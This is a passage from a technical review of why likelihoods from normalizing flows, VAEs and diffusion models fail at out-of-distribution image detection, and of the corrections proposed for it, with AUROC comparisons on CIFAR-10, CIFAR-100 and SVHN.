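where $u$ runs over the pixels, $k$ over the waves, and $k_1$ is the number of times a wave repeats across the 32 columns. The phases do not appear in the formula. Changing them moves the edges around but leaves the average squared difference between neighbours as it was, so a score based on such differences would be expected to follow the amplitudes. The new information is that the phases contribute so little beyond this. Even so, a correlation cannot reveal a loss that affects all images equally. Every mixed image might be less probable than a real photograph because its amplitudes and phases do not belong together.

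Kim and Yoon used a ResNet-152 classifier trained on ImageNet to measure how similar each test image was to the training images. They then gave the flow only Gaussian noise, without the image, and made the noise stronger for less similar images. The flow's likelihood separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.994, although it reflected only the strength of the noise and all the information about content came from the ResNet. Adding the noise to the actual image gave an AUROC of 0.992, and using the ResNet's similarity directly gave 0.995.

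### Inside a coupling layer

RealNVP and Glow are stacks of coupling layers. Each layer divides its input into two parts, $x_{\text{id}}$, which passes through unchanged, and $x_{\text{change}}$, which the layer transforms. A neural network looks at $x_{\text{id}}$ and outputs a shift $t$ and a log-scale $s$ for every value in the other part:

$$y_{\text{id}} = x_{\text{id}}, \qquad y_{\text{change}} = \big(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\big)\cdot \exp\big(s(x_{\text{id}})\big).$$

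The layer is easy to invert because it leaves $x_{\text{id}}$ unchanged, so the network can recompute the same $t$ and $s$ from it. The log-determinant of its Jacobian is the sum of the log-scales, $\sum_i s(x_{\text{id}})_i$.

Large values of $s$ therefore raise the likelihood, but they also magnify whatever remains after the shift, and if the result is far from zero, the Gaussian latent density falls. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a large $s$ raises the likelihood overall only when $-t$ is a close estimate of $x_{\text{change}}$. In effect, the layer masks some of the pixels and predicts them from the rest.

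A simplified case shows how much a good prediction is worth. Consider a single hidden value and a flow with only one layer, and let $e = x_{\text{change}} + t$ be the prediction error. With a standard Gaussian as the latent density, this value contributes

$$s - \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 \exp(2s) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi$$

to the log-likelihood. If the errors have a typical size $\tau$, meaning that the average of $e^2$ is $\tau^2$, the best choice is $\exp(s) = 1/\tau$, and the average contribution becomes $-\log\tau$ plus a constant. Halving the typical error thus adds $\log 2$, exactly one bit, for every hidden value. The gap that Nalisnick and colleagues measured between SVHN and CIFAR-10 was 1.07 bits per value. In this simplified flow, prediction errors a little under half as large on house numbers would produce it.

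The same calculation explains why their constant-volume Glow still gave SVHN the higher likelihood. With $s$ fixed at zero, the contribution is $-\tfrac{1}{2}e^2$ plus a constant, so smaller errors still raise the likelihood, now through the latent density. In an ordinary Glow, nearly all of the effect comes through the determinant. Lu and colleagues found that the ranking of CIFAR-10 images by total likelihood had a correlation of 0.9975 with their ranking by log-determinant and 0.588 with their ranking by latent density. The calculation is also consistent with the effect of invisible noise, since a layer that could predict a flat patch of wall to within one brightness level can no longer do so once each pixel has random noise of 1.6 levels.

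RealNVP often splits the pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so each hidden pixel has visible pixels on all four sides. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the outputs of a small RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST and found that it predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits about as well as those of clothes, although it had not been trained on digits. The log-scales were highest in plain areas, where the network only has to predict that a pixel surrounded by black is black. Glow rearranges each small block of pixels into separate channels and splits the channels, which also lets the network predict pixels from their neighbours.

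Flows have changed since then. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), interest in them declined around 2021 and 2022 and revived in 2025, when a team at Apple introduced TarFlow, which is built from transformer blocks. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising*, describe a successor that still trains on likelihood and produces competitive images on ImageNet at up to 256 pixels. These models predict each value from all the earlier ones instead of from a fixed half. In the form given in *STARFlow* (2025), a layer computes

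$$z_d = \frac{x_d - \mu(x_{<d})}{\sigma(x_{<d})}, \qquad \log\lvert\det\rvert = -\sum_d \log \sigma(x_{<d}).$$

A small $\sigma$ has the same effect as a large $s$, and it raises the overall likelihood only when the prediction $\mu$ is close to the actual value. Better generated images are therefore no reason to expect better detection from the raw likelihood. The reversal doesn't require coupling layers, since it also occurs in Bomatter and colleagues' continuous flow, which has none.

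### How layers pass pixels to one another

Hiding large areas of an image at once should solve the problem if prediction from adjacent pixels is the only cause. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this with a horizontal mask in a three-layer RealNVP. The first layer changed the bottom half of the image based on the top half, the second did the reverse, and the third changed the bottom half again. They trained the model on images of clothes and then gave it an image of a digit.

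The first layer predicted the bottom half badly, as expected. The second layer then reconstructed the top half of the digit almost perfectly, although a network trained only on clothes could not have inferred it from the bottom half of a digit. It could do this because the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, which the second layer then decoded. Kirichenko and colleagues call this coupling layer co-adaptation. It works for digits as well as clothes because copying pixels doesn't require recognising the object.

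A cycle mask, designed to make the copying harder, divides the image into quarters. Each layer changes one quarter based on the previous one, so information has to pass through the other three quarters before it can help predict the quarter it came from. With eight coupling layers in every model, the checkerboard mask gave OOD images the higher likelihood, as usual, and the horizontal mask narrowed the gap but still left them higher on average. Under the cycle mask, FashionMNIST had a higher likelihood than MNIST, while CelebA's likelihood remained slightly below SVHN's.

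### The contribution of each scale

Glow works at several scales. Before each scale, it folds every 2 × 2 block of positions into one position with four times as many channels. After each scale except the last, it sets aside half of the remaining values as finished latent variables, so only some of the 3,072 values pass through every layer. A three-scale Glow on CIFAR images has the following sizes.

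| Scale | Grid | Values entering | Values set aside as latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 × 16 | 3,072 | 1,536 |
| 2 | 8 × 8 | 1,536 | 768 |
| 3 | 4 × 4 | 768 | 768 |

Let $h_0 = x$ be the image, $z_i$ the latents that scale $i$ sets aside, and $h_i$ the values it passes on, with nothing passed on after scale 3. The log-likelihood is then a sum of one term for each scale:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{3}\left[\log p(z_i) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial (z_i, h_i)}{\partial h_{i-1}}\right|\right].$$

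The terms separate this cleanly only if each $z_i$ has its own fixed distribution. As Schirrmeister and colleagues mention, many versions of Glow make the distribution of the earlier latents depend on the later ones. This dependence mixes the terms.

They found that the early scales dominate the total, which is unsurprising given the sizes in the table. The first scale supplies half of the latents, and its determinant covers all 3,072 values, while the last scale's covers only 768. The first scale also works closest to the original pixels, where predicting neighbours is easiest. The last scale works on a coarse 4 × 4 grid, in which each position can draw on a large part of the picture. If Glow captures anything about whole objects, the last scale is where that should appear, and its term alone was a better detector than the full likelihood.

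### Worse density models that detect better

Kirichenko and colleagues also tried to stop the copying by limiting the network that produces $s$ and $t$. They inserted two fully connected layers into its middle, the first to reduce the signal to $l$ numbers and the second to expand it again. With a small $l$, the network cannot reproduce its input pixel by pixel and has to summarise it. They trained on FashionMNIST with $l$ set to 100, 50 and 10.

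All three models gave the clothes a higher likelihood than the digits, whereas the unrestricted RealNVP did the opposite. The two sets of scores still overlapped considerably at $l = 100$ but were much further apart at 50 and 10. In the model with $l = 10$, some middle layers predicted shapes resembling clothes when the input was a digit, so the network had begun to use features specific to its training data. The same restriction helped less on CelebA, where SVHN still had a slightly higher likelihood.

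A NeurIPS reviewer of *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) asked whether the bottleneck had also lowered the likelihood of the clothes. Schirrmeister and colleagues measured such a drop directly with another restriction. They replaced Glow's convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position, with fully connected layers, which have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours.

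| Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST | Bits per dimension (lower is a better fit) | AUROC on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 2.9 | 0.15 |
| Fully connected | 4.8 | 0.81 |

The fully connected model uses 1.9 more bits per pixel, or about 1,500 more bits per 784-pixel image, so by the usual standard it is much worse. Yet it usually assigns digits a lower likelihood than clothes, while the convolutional model assigns them a higher one. The convolutional model gains most of its likelihood from rules that hold for nearly any image. Without convolutions, the network has to learn from the clothes which pixels go together, and what it learns transfers less well to digits.

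It is unclear whether these repairs help with near-OOD detection, because digits and clothes look very different and Kirichenko and colleagues did not try the bottleneck or the cycle mask on a closer pair such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Another NeurIPS reviewer noted that variational autoencoders usually have a bottleneck already and fail in the same way, so a bottleneck alone is not enough.

### The bit budget

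A probability model is a compression scheme, since an image with probability $p$ can be stored in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. Nalisnick and colleagues reported 3.46 bits per dimension for Glow. At that rate, a CIFAR-10 image takes $3.46 \times 3{,}072$, or about 10,600 bits. Naming one of ten equally common classes takes $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits, which is about 0.03% of the total. Papers usually report likelihoods to two decimal places, and a change of 0.01 bits per dimension is 31 bits per image, more than nine times as many as the label takes.

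Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) used this argument in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* to explain why telling a generative model the class of each image hardly improves its likelihood, and sometimes makes it slightly worse. With $C$ classes, the label can raise the log-likelihood of an image by at most $\log C$, so a model that ignores the label loses almost nothing in likelihood. *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016) had also reported that class labels made no big difference to the likelihood on ImageNet, though they greatly improved the look of the generated images. Naming one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes provides only about 0.003 bits per pixel value.

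A model can have a high likelihood despite even worse faults. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) considers a mixture that draws from an excellent model 1% of the time and from white noise the other 99%. Its density is never less than a hundredth of the excellent model's, so its log-likelihood is lower by at most $\log 100$, or 4.61 nats. The log-likelihoods of different CIFAR-10 models can differ by thousands of nats. A model that almost always generates noise could therefore have a higher likelihood than one that generates recognisable pictures.

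Fetaya and colleagues then tested whether a flow that does learn the classes can use them to spot a mismatch. They trained versions of Glow with a separate latent distribution for each CIFAR-10 class. The plain version classified 56.8% of test images correctly at 3.47 bits per dimension. The most accurate version reached 84.0%, but its likelihood was worse, at 3.53 bits per dimension. The difference of 0.06 is more than fifty times the information the label carries per dimension, so training on likelihood alone would favour the worse classifier.

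They next scored each image with its correct label and with the most probable wrong one, and the two histograms of log-likelihoods were nearly the same. To give the right class out of ten a probability of 99.999%, a model needs a log-likelihood for it that is only about 20 bits higher than for any other. That is enough for a classifier, which compares labels for the same image, but a detector compares different images, whose log-likelihoods vary by far more than 20 bits. If they vary with a standard deviation of 1,000 bits, and the wrong content lowers an image's log-likelihood by 20 bits, the AUROC is 0.506.

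Fetaya and colleagues averaged pairs of images from different classes, pixel by pixel. Blends of MNIST digits had much lower likelihoods than real digits, but blends of CIFAR-10 photographs had higher likelihoods than the originals, although they show nothing that exists. Averaging photographs reduces the differences between neighbouring pixels, which makes the result easier to predict.

### What the budget leaves open

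None of this proves that a pixel likelihood must fail on new classes. Specifying which of ten familiar classes an image belongs to takes 3.3 bits, but that figure does not limit how improbable an exact density could make an image from an eleventh class.

Suppose the world contains 100 equally varied classes that never overlap, and the training data cover ten of them. An exact density gives the other 90 a probability of zero, so their images have a log-likelihood of minus infinity and detection is perfect. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all 100 classes gives each training image a tenth of the correct density, which lowers the log-likelihood by 3.3 bits, and it cannot detect the new classes at all. Learning to exclude those classes would improve the training objective by only 3.3 bits out of 10,600 per image, so training weakly encourages it, though nothing prevents a model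 from learning it.

The same distinction appears in an exact formula for the gap between two datasets, which Kim and Yoon take from earlier work by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. With $p^*$ for the training distribution, $q$ for the other dataset and $p$ for the model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x)] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - \mathrm{KL}(p^*\|\,p) + H(q) - H(p^*).$$

The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable a dataset is, and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ measures how badly the model fits the other dataset. House numbers have a much lower entropy than CIFAR-10 photographs, which brings the gap below zero. But $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ has no upper limit, and if a model matched ten classes exactly, it would be very large on images of any other class. Glow gives CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 almost the same likelihoods. If their entropies are also about the same, the formula implies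 that Glow fits CIFAR-100 roughly as well as the data it was trained on.

Kirichenko and colleagues prove that training likelihood alone cannot rule out a model that assigns high density to OOD images. They start with any bounded density and a finite set of training images. They place a ball around each image, small enough that all the balls together hold less than half of the probability, and leave the density inside them unchanged. They then move the remaining probability into tiny regions around any chosen OOD images. This can make the density there arbitrarily high without changing the training likelihood. A flow's behavior away from its training images therefore depends on its architecture and on how it learns.

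The architecture does not prevent the distinction either. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 images and lower that of SVHN house numbers, and it separated the two clearly. However, it gave CelebA faces about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10 images, so training it to reject house numbers did not make it reject unfamiliar images in general.

A third NeurIPS reviewer thought the paper went too far in concluding that flows represent only visual appearance. The reviewer estimated that an image's semantic content takes up perhaps 20 bits and its pixel values 20,000, so a variation of one part in a thousand in the local statistics would obscure the content. The likelihood would then be a poor score for detecting out-of-distribution images even if the flow had learned the content correctly. The reviewer also noted that the evidence of copying came from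 the first two or three layers. The first layers of an image classifier detect edges, which are present in every class, yet the classifier can still tell the classes apart.

One of the paper's own experiments supports this objection. Kirichenko and colleagues encoded images with a RealNVP trained on CelebA, replaced the latents for a 10 × 10 square in the centre with random ones, and decoded the result. The rest of the image barely changed, which confirms that the latents are laid out like the pixels. The decoded square contained part of a face, even when the image was a house number. The model had learned enough about faces to produce this, but it still assigned most house numbers a higher likelihood than the faces it was trained on.

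## Corrections to the pixel likelihood

Most repairs proposed between 2018 and 2020 keep the pixel model and change the score computed from it. They were mainly meant to fix the reversal on house numbers. Many do, but they improve detection very little on CIFAR-100.

The table gives AUROCs for Glow models trained on CIFAR-10. The figures for the raw likelihood, the typicality test, WAIC and DoSE come from *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which compares all four on the same trained models. Ganguly and colleagues published the figures for the background model in 2024. The remaining three rows are from Schirrmeister and colleagues, whose own Glow model scored 0.517 and 0.088 with the raw likelihood.

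| Score | CIFAR-100 (near) | SVHN (far) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 0.520 | 0.064 |
| Typicality test | 0.548 | 0.870 |
| WAIC over five models | 0.532 | 0.143 |
| Ratio to a background model | 0.481 | 0.642 |
| Likelihood corrected for compressed file size | 0.573 | 0.754 |
| Ratio to a model of general images | 0.668 | 0.939 |
| Last scale of Glow alone | 0.600 | 0.929 |
| DoSE | 0.569 | 0.973 |

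Even the small gains on CIFAR-100 can disappear once a detector uses a threshold. According to Ganguly and colleagues, DoSE must reject 92% of CIFAR-10 images to catch 95% of CIFAR-100 images. The raw likelihood does equally badly, and random guessing would reject 95%.

### Typical values

An input can lie outside a model's typical set because its likelihood is too high as well as because it is too low. In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues turned this into a test for a batch of $M$ images. It flags the batch if

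$$\left|\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) \;-\; \hat H\,\right| > \epsilon,$$

where $\hat H$ estimates the model's entropy, the average of $-\log p(x)$ over its own samples. To set $\epsilon$, they drew batches of the same size from held-out ID images and chose the value that 99% of them passed. With $M = 1$, the left-hand side is the single-image score in the table.

The natural way to estimate $\hat H$ is to sample images from the model, but with this estimate a Glow trained on FashionMNIST flagged no batches of 25 images from NotMNIST, a set of letters. When Nalisnick and colleagues averaged over the training images instead, it flagged every batch. The version they adopted therefore tests whether a batch has about the same likelihood as the training data, which is a weaker condition than lying in the model's typical set.

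CIFAR-100 images meet that condition almost as often as CIFAR-10 images do. The test detects 20% of CIFAR-100 batches of 150 images. If the log-likelihoods of both datasets are roughly normal with the same spread, this rate implies that their averages differ by about 0.14 standard deviations. A one-sided rule for single images would then have an AUROC of about 0.54, and the test would need batches of about 900 images for a 95% detection rate.

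The test may fail to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 simply because it uses one number, which is nearly the same for both datasets. Nalisnick and colleagues were not surprised by the failure, because they took CIFAR-10 to be a subset of CIFAR-100, and their proof that the test eventually works has an exception for subsets. But the two datasets have no classes in common, and the exception covers the reverse case, where the OOD data's typical set lies inside the model's.

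DoSE looks at several numbers. It takes its name from the density of states in statistical physics, which describes how many configurations of a system share a given value of some quantity. The detector computes statistics $T_j(x)$ for every training image, fits a smooth one-dimensional density $\hat q_j$ to the values of each, and scores a new image by

$$S(x) = -\sum_j \log \hat q_j\big(T_j(x)\big).$$

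For Glow, DoSE uses the log-likelihood and its two parts, the latent density and the log-determinant. An image can have an ordinary log-likelihood even when its parts are unusual. This happens with CIFAR-10 images when Glow is trained on CelebA, where the typicality test has an AUROC of 0.634 and DoSE has 0.861. A DoSE variant that draws one boundary around all three statistics reaches 0.949.

When trained on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the same two versions score only 0.569 and 0.571, so the parts are hardly more informative than the total. DoSE also fails to detect upside-down CIFAR-10 images (0.533). Forte later used the same method with different statistics.

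### Disagreement between models

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, suspected that the high likelihoods of OOD images were partly estimation errors, which should vary from one trained model to the next. They trained five models with different starting weights and penalized disagreement among them:

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)].$$

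Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of one model, and a low score suggests that the input is out-of-distribution. The name comes from the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion in statistics.

Choi and colleagues did not expect WAIC to work on SVHN. In a toy ensemble of Gaussians, WAIC, like the likelihood, was highest at the origin, so it could not recognise points that were too probable. Yet their Glow ensemble rejected SVHN's house numbers. *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues, 2021) lists its AUROC as 1.000.

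Others could not repeat this result. Nalisnick and colleagues found that SVHN scores overlapped with or exceeded those of CIFAR-10. The DoSE comparison gives 0.143, and Wang, Dai and colleagues measured 0.14 with a variational autoencoder in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020).

WAIC's formula may explain the conflict. In the results that Nalisnick and colleagues published in 2018, the log-likelihood of SVHN is about 2,280 nats higher than that of CIFAR-10. WAIC's penalty is the variance across models, so if that variance were zero on CIFAR-10, a standard deviation of 48 nats on SVHN would cancel the difference. That is about 0.02 bits per dimension, so small changes in training could decide whether WAIC succeeds or fails completely. On CIFAR-100, WAIC barely differs from the raw likelihood, which suggests that the likelihoods of those images vary hardly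 more across models than those of in-distribution images.

### Likelihood ratios

Three of the repairs subtract the part of the log-likelihood that any photograph of similar smoothness would receive. All have the form

$$\log p_{\text{in}}(x) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x),$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the model of the training data, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is some reference, and a low value is suspicious. Bishop's rule amounts to using a constant for $p_{\text{ref}}$.

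In 2019 Ren and colleagues proposed using a background model as the reference. They trained it on the same images after randomly changing some pixels, which should destroy the objects but preserve the statistics of the background. They reported an AUROC of 0.93 on SVHN with a PixelCNN.

Later results on SVHN vary widely. Wang and colleagues obtained 0.96 with a variational autoencoder and 0.79 with PixelCNN++, while Ganguly and colleagues report 0.642 with Glow. In the DoSE comparison, the ratio scored 0.064 on SVHN and 0.520 on CIFAR-100, the same as the raw likelihood. The DoSE paper speculates that the ratio might do better with a different kind of model, because models such as variational autoencoders may not split the likelihood into background and content the way autoregressive models do.

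No version works on the near case. Ganguly and colleagues report 0.481 for CIFAR-100, and the two models that Wang and colleagues tested scored 0.40 and 0.45 on a subset of it. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have similar backgrounds, so there is little background effect to remove.

Serrà and colleagues, also in 2019, used an image compressor as the reference. If a lossless format such as PNG stores an image in $L(x)$ bits, one can treat $2^{-L(x)}$ as a probability, and the score becomes $\log_2 p_{\text{in}}(x) + L(x)$. A smooth image has a high likelihood but also compresses to a small file, so the two effects partly cancel.

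Their published AUROCs, including 0.950 on SVHN, compare training images from CIFAR-10 with test images from the other dataset. A model may score its own training images differently from new ones, so Schirrmeister and colleagues repeated the method with test images from both datasets and got 0.754 on SVHN. They also found that, for a Glow trained on SVHN, the correction lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.983 to 0.744. PNG and Glow exploit different regularities in an image, and the corrected score still reflects that difference after the subtraction.

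Schirrmeister and colleagues therefore used a second, general Glow, trained on a million images from 80 Million Tiny Images, as the reference. The CIFAR-10 Glow was initialized from this model, so the two should share most of their biases. When they replaced the reference with a general PixelCNN++, the AUROC fell from 0.668 to 0.534 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.939 to 0.166 on SVHN.

The general Glow encodes CIFAR-10 at 3.41 bits per dimension and the specialised one at 3.36. Training on CIFAR-10 therefore reduced the code length by about 150 bits per image out of more than 10,000. The likelihood ratio keeps that difference and removes most of the rest. It gives the best result on CIFAR-100 in the table, but when CIFAR-100 is the training data and CIFAR-10 is the OOD set, the AUROC is only 0.528.

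A reference model trained on more similar images can help. Schirrmeister and colleagues also trained a model on one type of brain scan and tested it on three others. The raw likelihood scored 0.533, the ratio to the Tiny Images model 0.683, and the ratio to a model of all four scan types 0.783. However, that last reference model was also trained on the OOD types.

### The last scale

Because the early scales of Glow dominate its likelihood, Schirrmeister and colleagues scored images by the last scale's term alone,

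$$c_3(x) = \log p(z_3) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial z_3}{\partial h_2}\right|,$$

where $h_2$ is what the second scale passes on and $z_3$ is the final set of latents.

Two results give good reason to think that $z_3$ reflects content. Decoding the last-scale latents of a CIFAR-10 photograph together with the earlier latents of a house number produced an image containing the object from the photograph. The last-scale terms of Glow models trained on different datasets had an average correlation of only 0.26, against 0.99 for the full likelihoods, so this part of the model depends on its training data.

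On SVHN the last scale scores 0.929, while the first two score 0.070 and 0.135. The last scale also scores highest on CIFAR-100, but the gap is small, with 0.600 against 0.507 and 0.535. Latents that determine which object appears do not necessarily make unfamiliar objects improbable. Taking the ratio to the general model at the last scale raised the CIFAR-100 score to 0.661, slightly below the score for the whole-image ratio, but lowered the SVHN score to 0.836.

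Havtorn and colleagues applied a related idea to hierarchical variational autoencoders, which have several layers of hidden codes, from fine detail up to general features. They compute the usual lower bound on the likelihood, $\mathcal{L}$, and a second bound, $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$, for which the model predicts the $k$ most detailed layers from those above them. The score, $\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^{>k}$, is large when the upper layers describe an image poorly and the detailed layers have to supply the missing information.

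The AUROC on SVHN was 0.811, or 0.891 with a stronger model. Both figures are somewhat inflated because Havtorn and colleagues chose the $k$ that worked best for each OOD dataset. Their main comparison uses SVHN and MNIST, both far-OOD cases.

### Training against other images

The scores on CIFAR-100 rise sharply if the model also learns from images that it should reject. Schirrmeister and colleagues added an outlier loss to the training of the CIFAR-10 Glow. For each image $x_g$ from Tiny Images, it adds

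$$-\lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p_g(x_g) - \log p_{\text{in}}(x_g)}{T}\right),$$

where $p_g$ is the general model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\lambda$ is a weight and $T = 1{,}000$ scales down the very large differences in log-likelihood. The loss falls as the CIFAR-10 model gives the general image a lower likelihood than the general model does.

With this loss, the raw likelihood alone reached an AUROC of 0.849 on CIFAR-100 and 0.955 on SVHN. The table compares the two best variants with an ordinary classifier that Schirrmeister and colleagues trained to distinguish the ID images from Tiny Images. The ratio in the second row uses an outlier loss for both models.

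| Detector | CIFAR-10 model, CIFAR-100 as OOD | CIFAR-10 model, SVHN as OOD | CIFAR-100 model, CIFAR-10 as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last scale with outlier loss | 0.854 | 0.964 | 0.619 |
| Ratio with outlier losses | 0.868 | 0.990 | 0.625 |
| Classifier, ID against Tiny Images | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

These results need care because both CIFAR datasets come from Tiny Images, so the outlier set may contain CIFAR images. Schirrmeister and colleagues describe an earlier outlier set, by Hendrycks and colleagues, as Tiny Images without the CIFAR images, but describe their own only as a million random images from Tiny Images. They mention a comparison with and without the CIFAR images, but it concerns bits per dimension, not detection.

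Exact copies probably matter little. A random million out of 80 million would include about 125 of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images. Even ranking all of those perfectly would raise the AUROC by only about 0.002. The choice of loss mattered much more, since the margin loss that Hendrycks and colleagues had used scored 0.723 on the same unfiltered images.

The larger problem is that the outliers come from the same source as the test set and presumably show many of the same kinds of objects. The model has in effect been trained on near-OOD images, which the other corrections do not use. This cannot be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10 also comes from Tiny Images and the CIFAR-100 model still detects it poorly. CIFAR-100 is probably harder to separate from general photographs because it is more varied.

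The outlier loss shows that a pixel density can reflect content when trained to do so. But the classifier does slightly better on the near pairs without modelling any density, so much of the improvement comes from the extra images.

### An energy-based exception

An energy-based model assigns each image a number $E(x)$ and defines its density as $p(x) = e^{-E(x)}/Z$. The constant $Z$ is too hard to compute, but it is the same for every image, so $E(x)$ is enough to rank them. Training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images the model generates, so it needs no separate outlier set. In 2021, Du and colleagues trained such a model on CIFAR-10 and reported an AUROC of 0.83 for detecting CIFAR-100 images, far above that of any other correction that uses no outlier images.

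An experiment by Wang and colleagues with an earlier energy-based model, from 2019, gives a reason to doubt that such models estimate the density more accurately. To get data whose true density was known, the researchers generated 80,000 images with a variational autoencoder, then trained the energy-based model on them. They made OOD images by setting half of the autoencoder's hidden code to zero. Like points near the centre of a Gaussian, these images have a higher density than the training data. An accurate model should therefore assign them a higher density, but the energy-based model's scores for the two sets overlapped much more than they should have.

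This error would help a detector. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model's density far from the training images depends more on its built-in biases than on the data, so a high AUROC on CIFAR-100 might come from a useful bias. On real data, the 2019 model avoided the reversal but still couldn't detect SVHN (AUROC 0.529).

### Tests with similar backgrounds and textures

Wang and colleagues also proposed a test of their own. A model predicts each pixel value from the earlier ones, and the test examines the prediction errors. For familiar images these should look like white noise, with no correlation between one error and another. For unfamiliar images the model misses some of the structure, so outlines of the objects remain in the errors. The test measures this with

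$$Q = d\sum_{l} \hat\rho_l^{\,2},$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values and $\hat\rho_l$ is the correlation between errors $l$ positions apart. Wang and colleagues used only multiples of 96, which pair each value with those directly below it in the image. Errors that repeat the same few values over and over can have a perfectly typical total size and so pass a typicality test, but $Q$ will catch them.

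They first applied the white-noise test to a plain multivariate Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10 pixels. The Gaussian's raw likelihood scored 0.02 on SVHN, so the reversal does not require a deep network. The white-noise test scored 0.95. Linear correlations between pixels are therefore enough to pass the standard far test, so a high SVHN score is not evidence that a detector responds to content.

A harder test again used CIFAR-10 as the ID data, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data after removing all its vehicles and all its animals except insects. The remaining classes, such as flowers, furniture and trees, differ clearly in meaning from CIFAR-10 but come from the same collection. No score exceeded 0.61 with PixelCNN++ or 0.60 with the Gaussian. The white-noise test worked only on the reconstruction errors of a variational autoencoder, where it scored 0.84 with 64 hidden values and 0.80 with 512.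 The file-size correction reached 0.73 with the larger autoencoder.

The 0.84 is a real exception, since the autoencoder was trained without outlier images. It is not directly comparable with the figures for the full CIFAR-100, because Wang and colleagues removed the classes most like those in CIFAR-10. Trees and furniture may also differ from animals and vehicles in texture, even when the photographs come from the same source.

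Wang and colleagues controlled the images more tightly with BigGAN, a generative adversarial network that produces ImageNet-style pictures of a requested class. Requesting two classes at half strength each produces hybrids. They used the hybrids as ID data and ordinary BigGAN images of the two classes as OOD data. They picked the classes by hand so that the backgrounds would be similar. The table gives AUROCs for the autoencoder with 64 hidden values.

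| Score | CIFAR-100 subset | Sea snake and electric ray | Bus and vending machine | Elephant and magpie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Two-sided likelihood | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| File-size correction | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| White-noise test | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The white-noise test no longer has a clear lead, and the raw likelihood beats it on two of the three BigGAN pairs. The raw likelihood depends mostly on local detail, so the hybrids may still have differed from the ordinary images in texture. The file-size correction is the best score for the elephants and magpies but does poorly on the buses and vending machines, where it falls to 0.48 with PixelCNN++. The OOD images in that pair were slightly harder to compress than the hybrids, but the correction relies on misleadingly probable images being simpler.

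## Diffusion models that work on pixels

Diffusion models generate far better images than the flows and autoencoders behind most of these corrections, but their likelihoods fail in the same way. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, scored images by the likelihood bound of a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 0.091 on SVHN and 0.521 on CIFAR-100, nearly the same as for Glow. Correcting the bound for compressed file size raised the SVHN figure to 0.921 but left CIFAR-100 at 0.519. For a model trained on SVHN, the same correction lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.990 to 0.080.

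Besides assigning a likelihood, a diffusion model can restore a damaged image and estimate the noise in an image at every noise level. Researchers have built detectors on both abilities. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) collects the AUROCs below, all with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

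| Detector | What it scores | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | CelebA | Network evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood bound | Denoising error over all noise levels | 0.521 | 0.091 | 0.574 | 1,000 |
| DDPM-OOD (2023) | Error in restoring a noised image | 0.536 | 0.390 | 0.659 | 350 |
| LMD (2023) | Error in repairing a masked image | 0.604 | 0.992 | 0.557 | 10,000 |
| MSMA (2020) | Size of the estimated noise at several levels | 0.615 | 0.957 | 1.000 | 10 |
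| DiffPath (2024) | Speed and curvature of the path to noise | 0.590 | 0.910 | 0.897 | 10 |
| SCOPED (2025) | Ratio of squared slope to curvature | 0.477 | 0.814 | 0.940 | about 4 |

Four of the six detectors do well on SVHN, but none exceeds an AUROC of 0.615 on CIFAR-100. At that AUROC, a detector has to reject 89% of CIFAR-10 images to catch 95% of CIFAR-100 images, assuming the scores of both datasets are roughly normal with the same spread. More computation does not help, since LMD runs its network a thousand times as often as MSMA and scores slightly lower. The best pixel-based result on CIFAR-100 in the same collection is still the 0.830 that Du and colleagues reported for their energy-based model in 2021.

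All the figures except SCOPED's come from Heng and colleagues, who ran the older methods themselves using open-source code. The original developers might have got better results from their own methods.

### Restoring a damaged image

DDPM-OOD and LMD both assume that a model restores familiar images better than unfamiliar ones. DDPM-OOD first adds noise to the image $x_0$:

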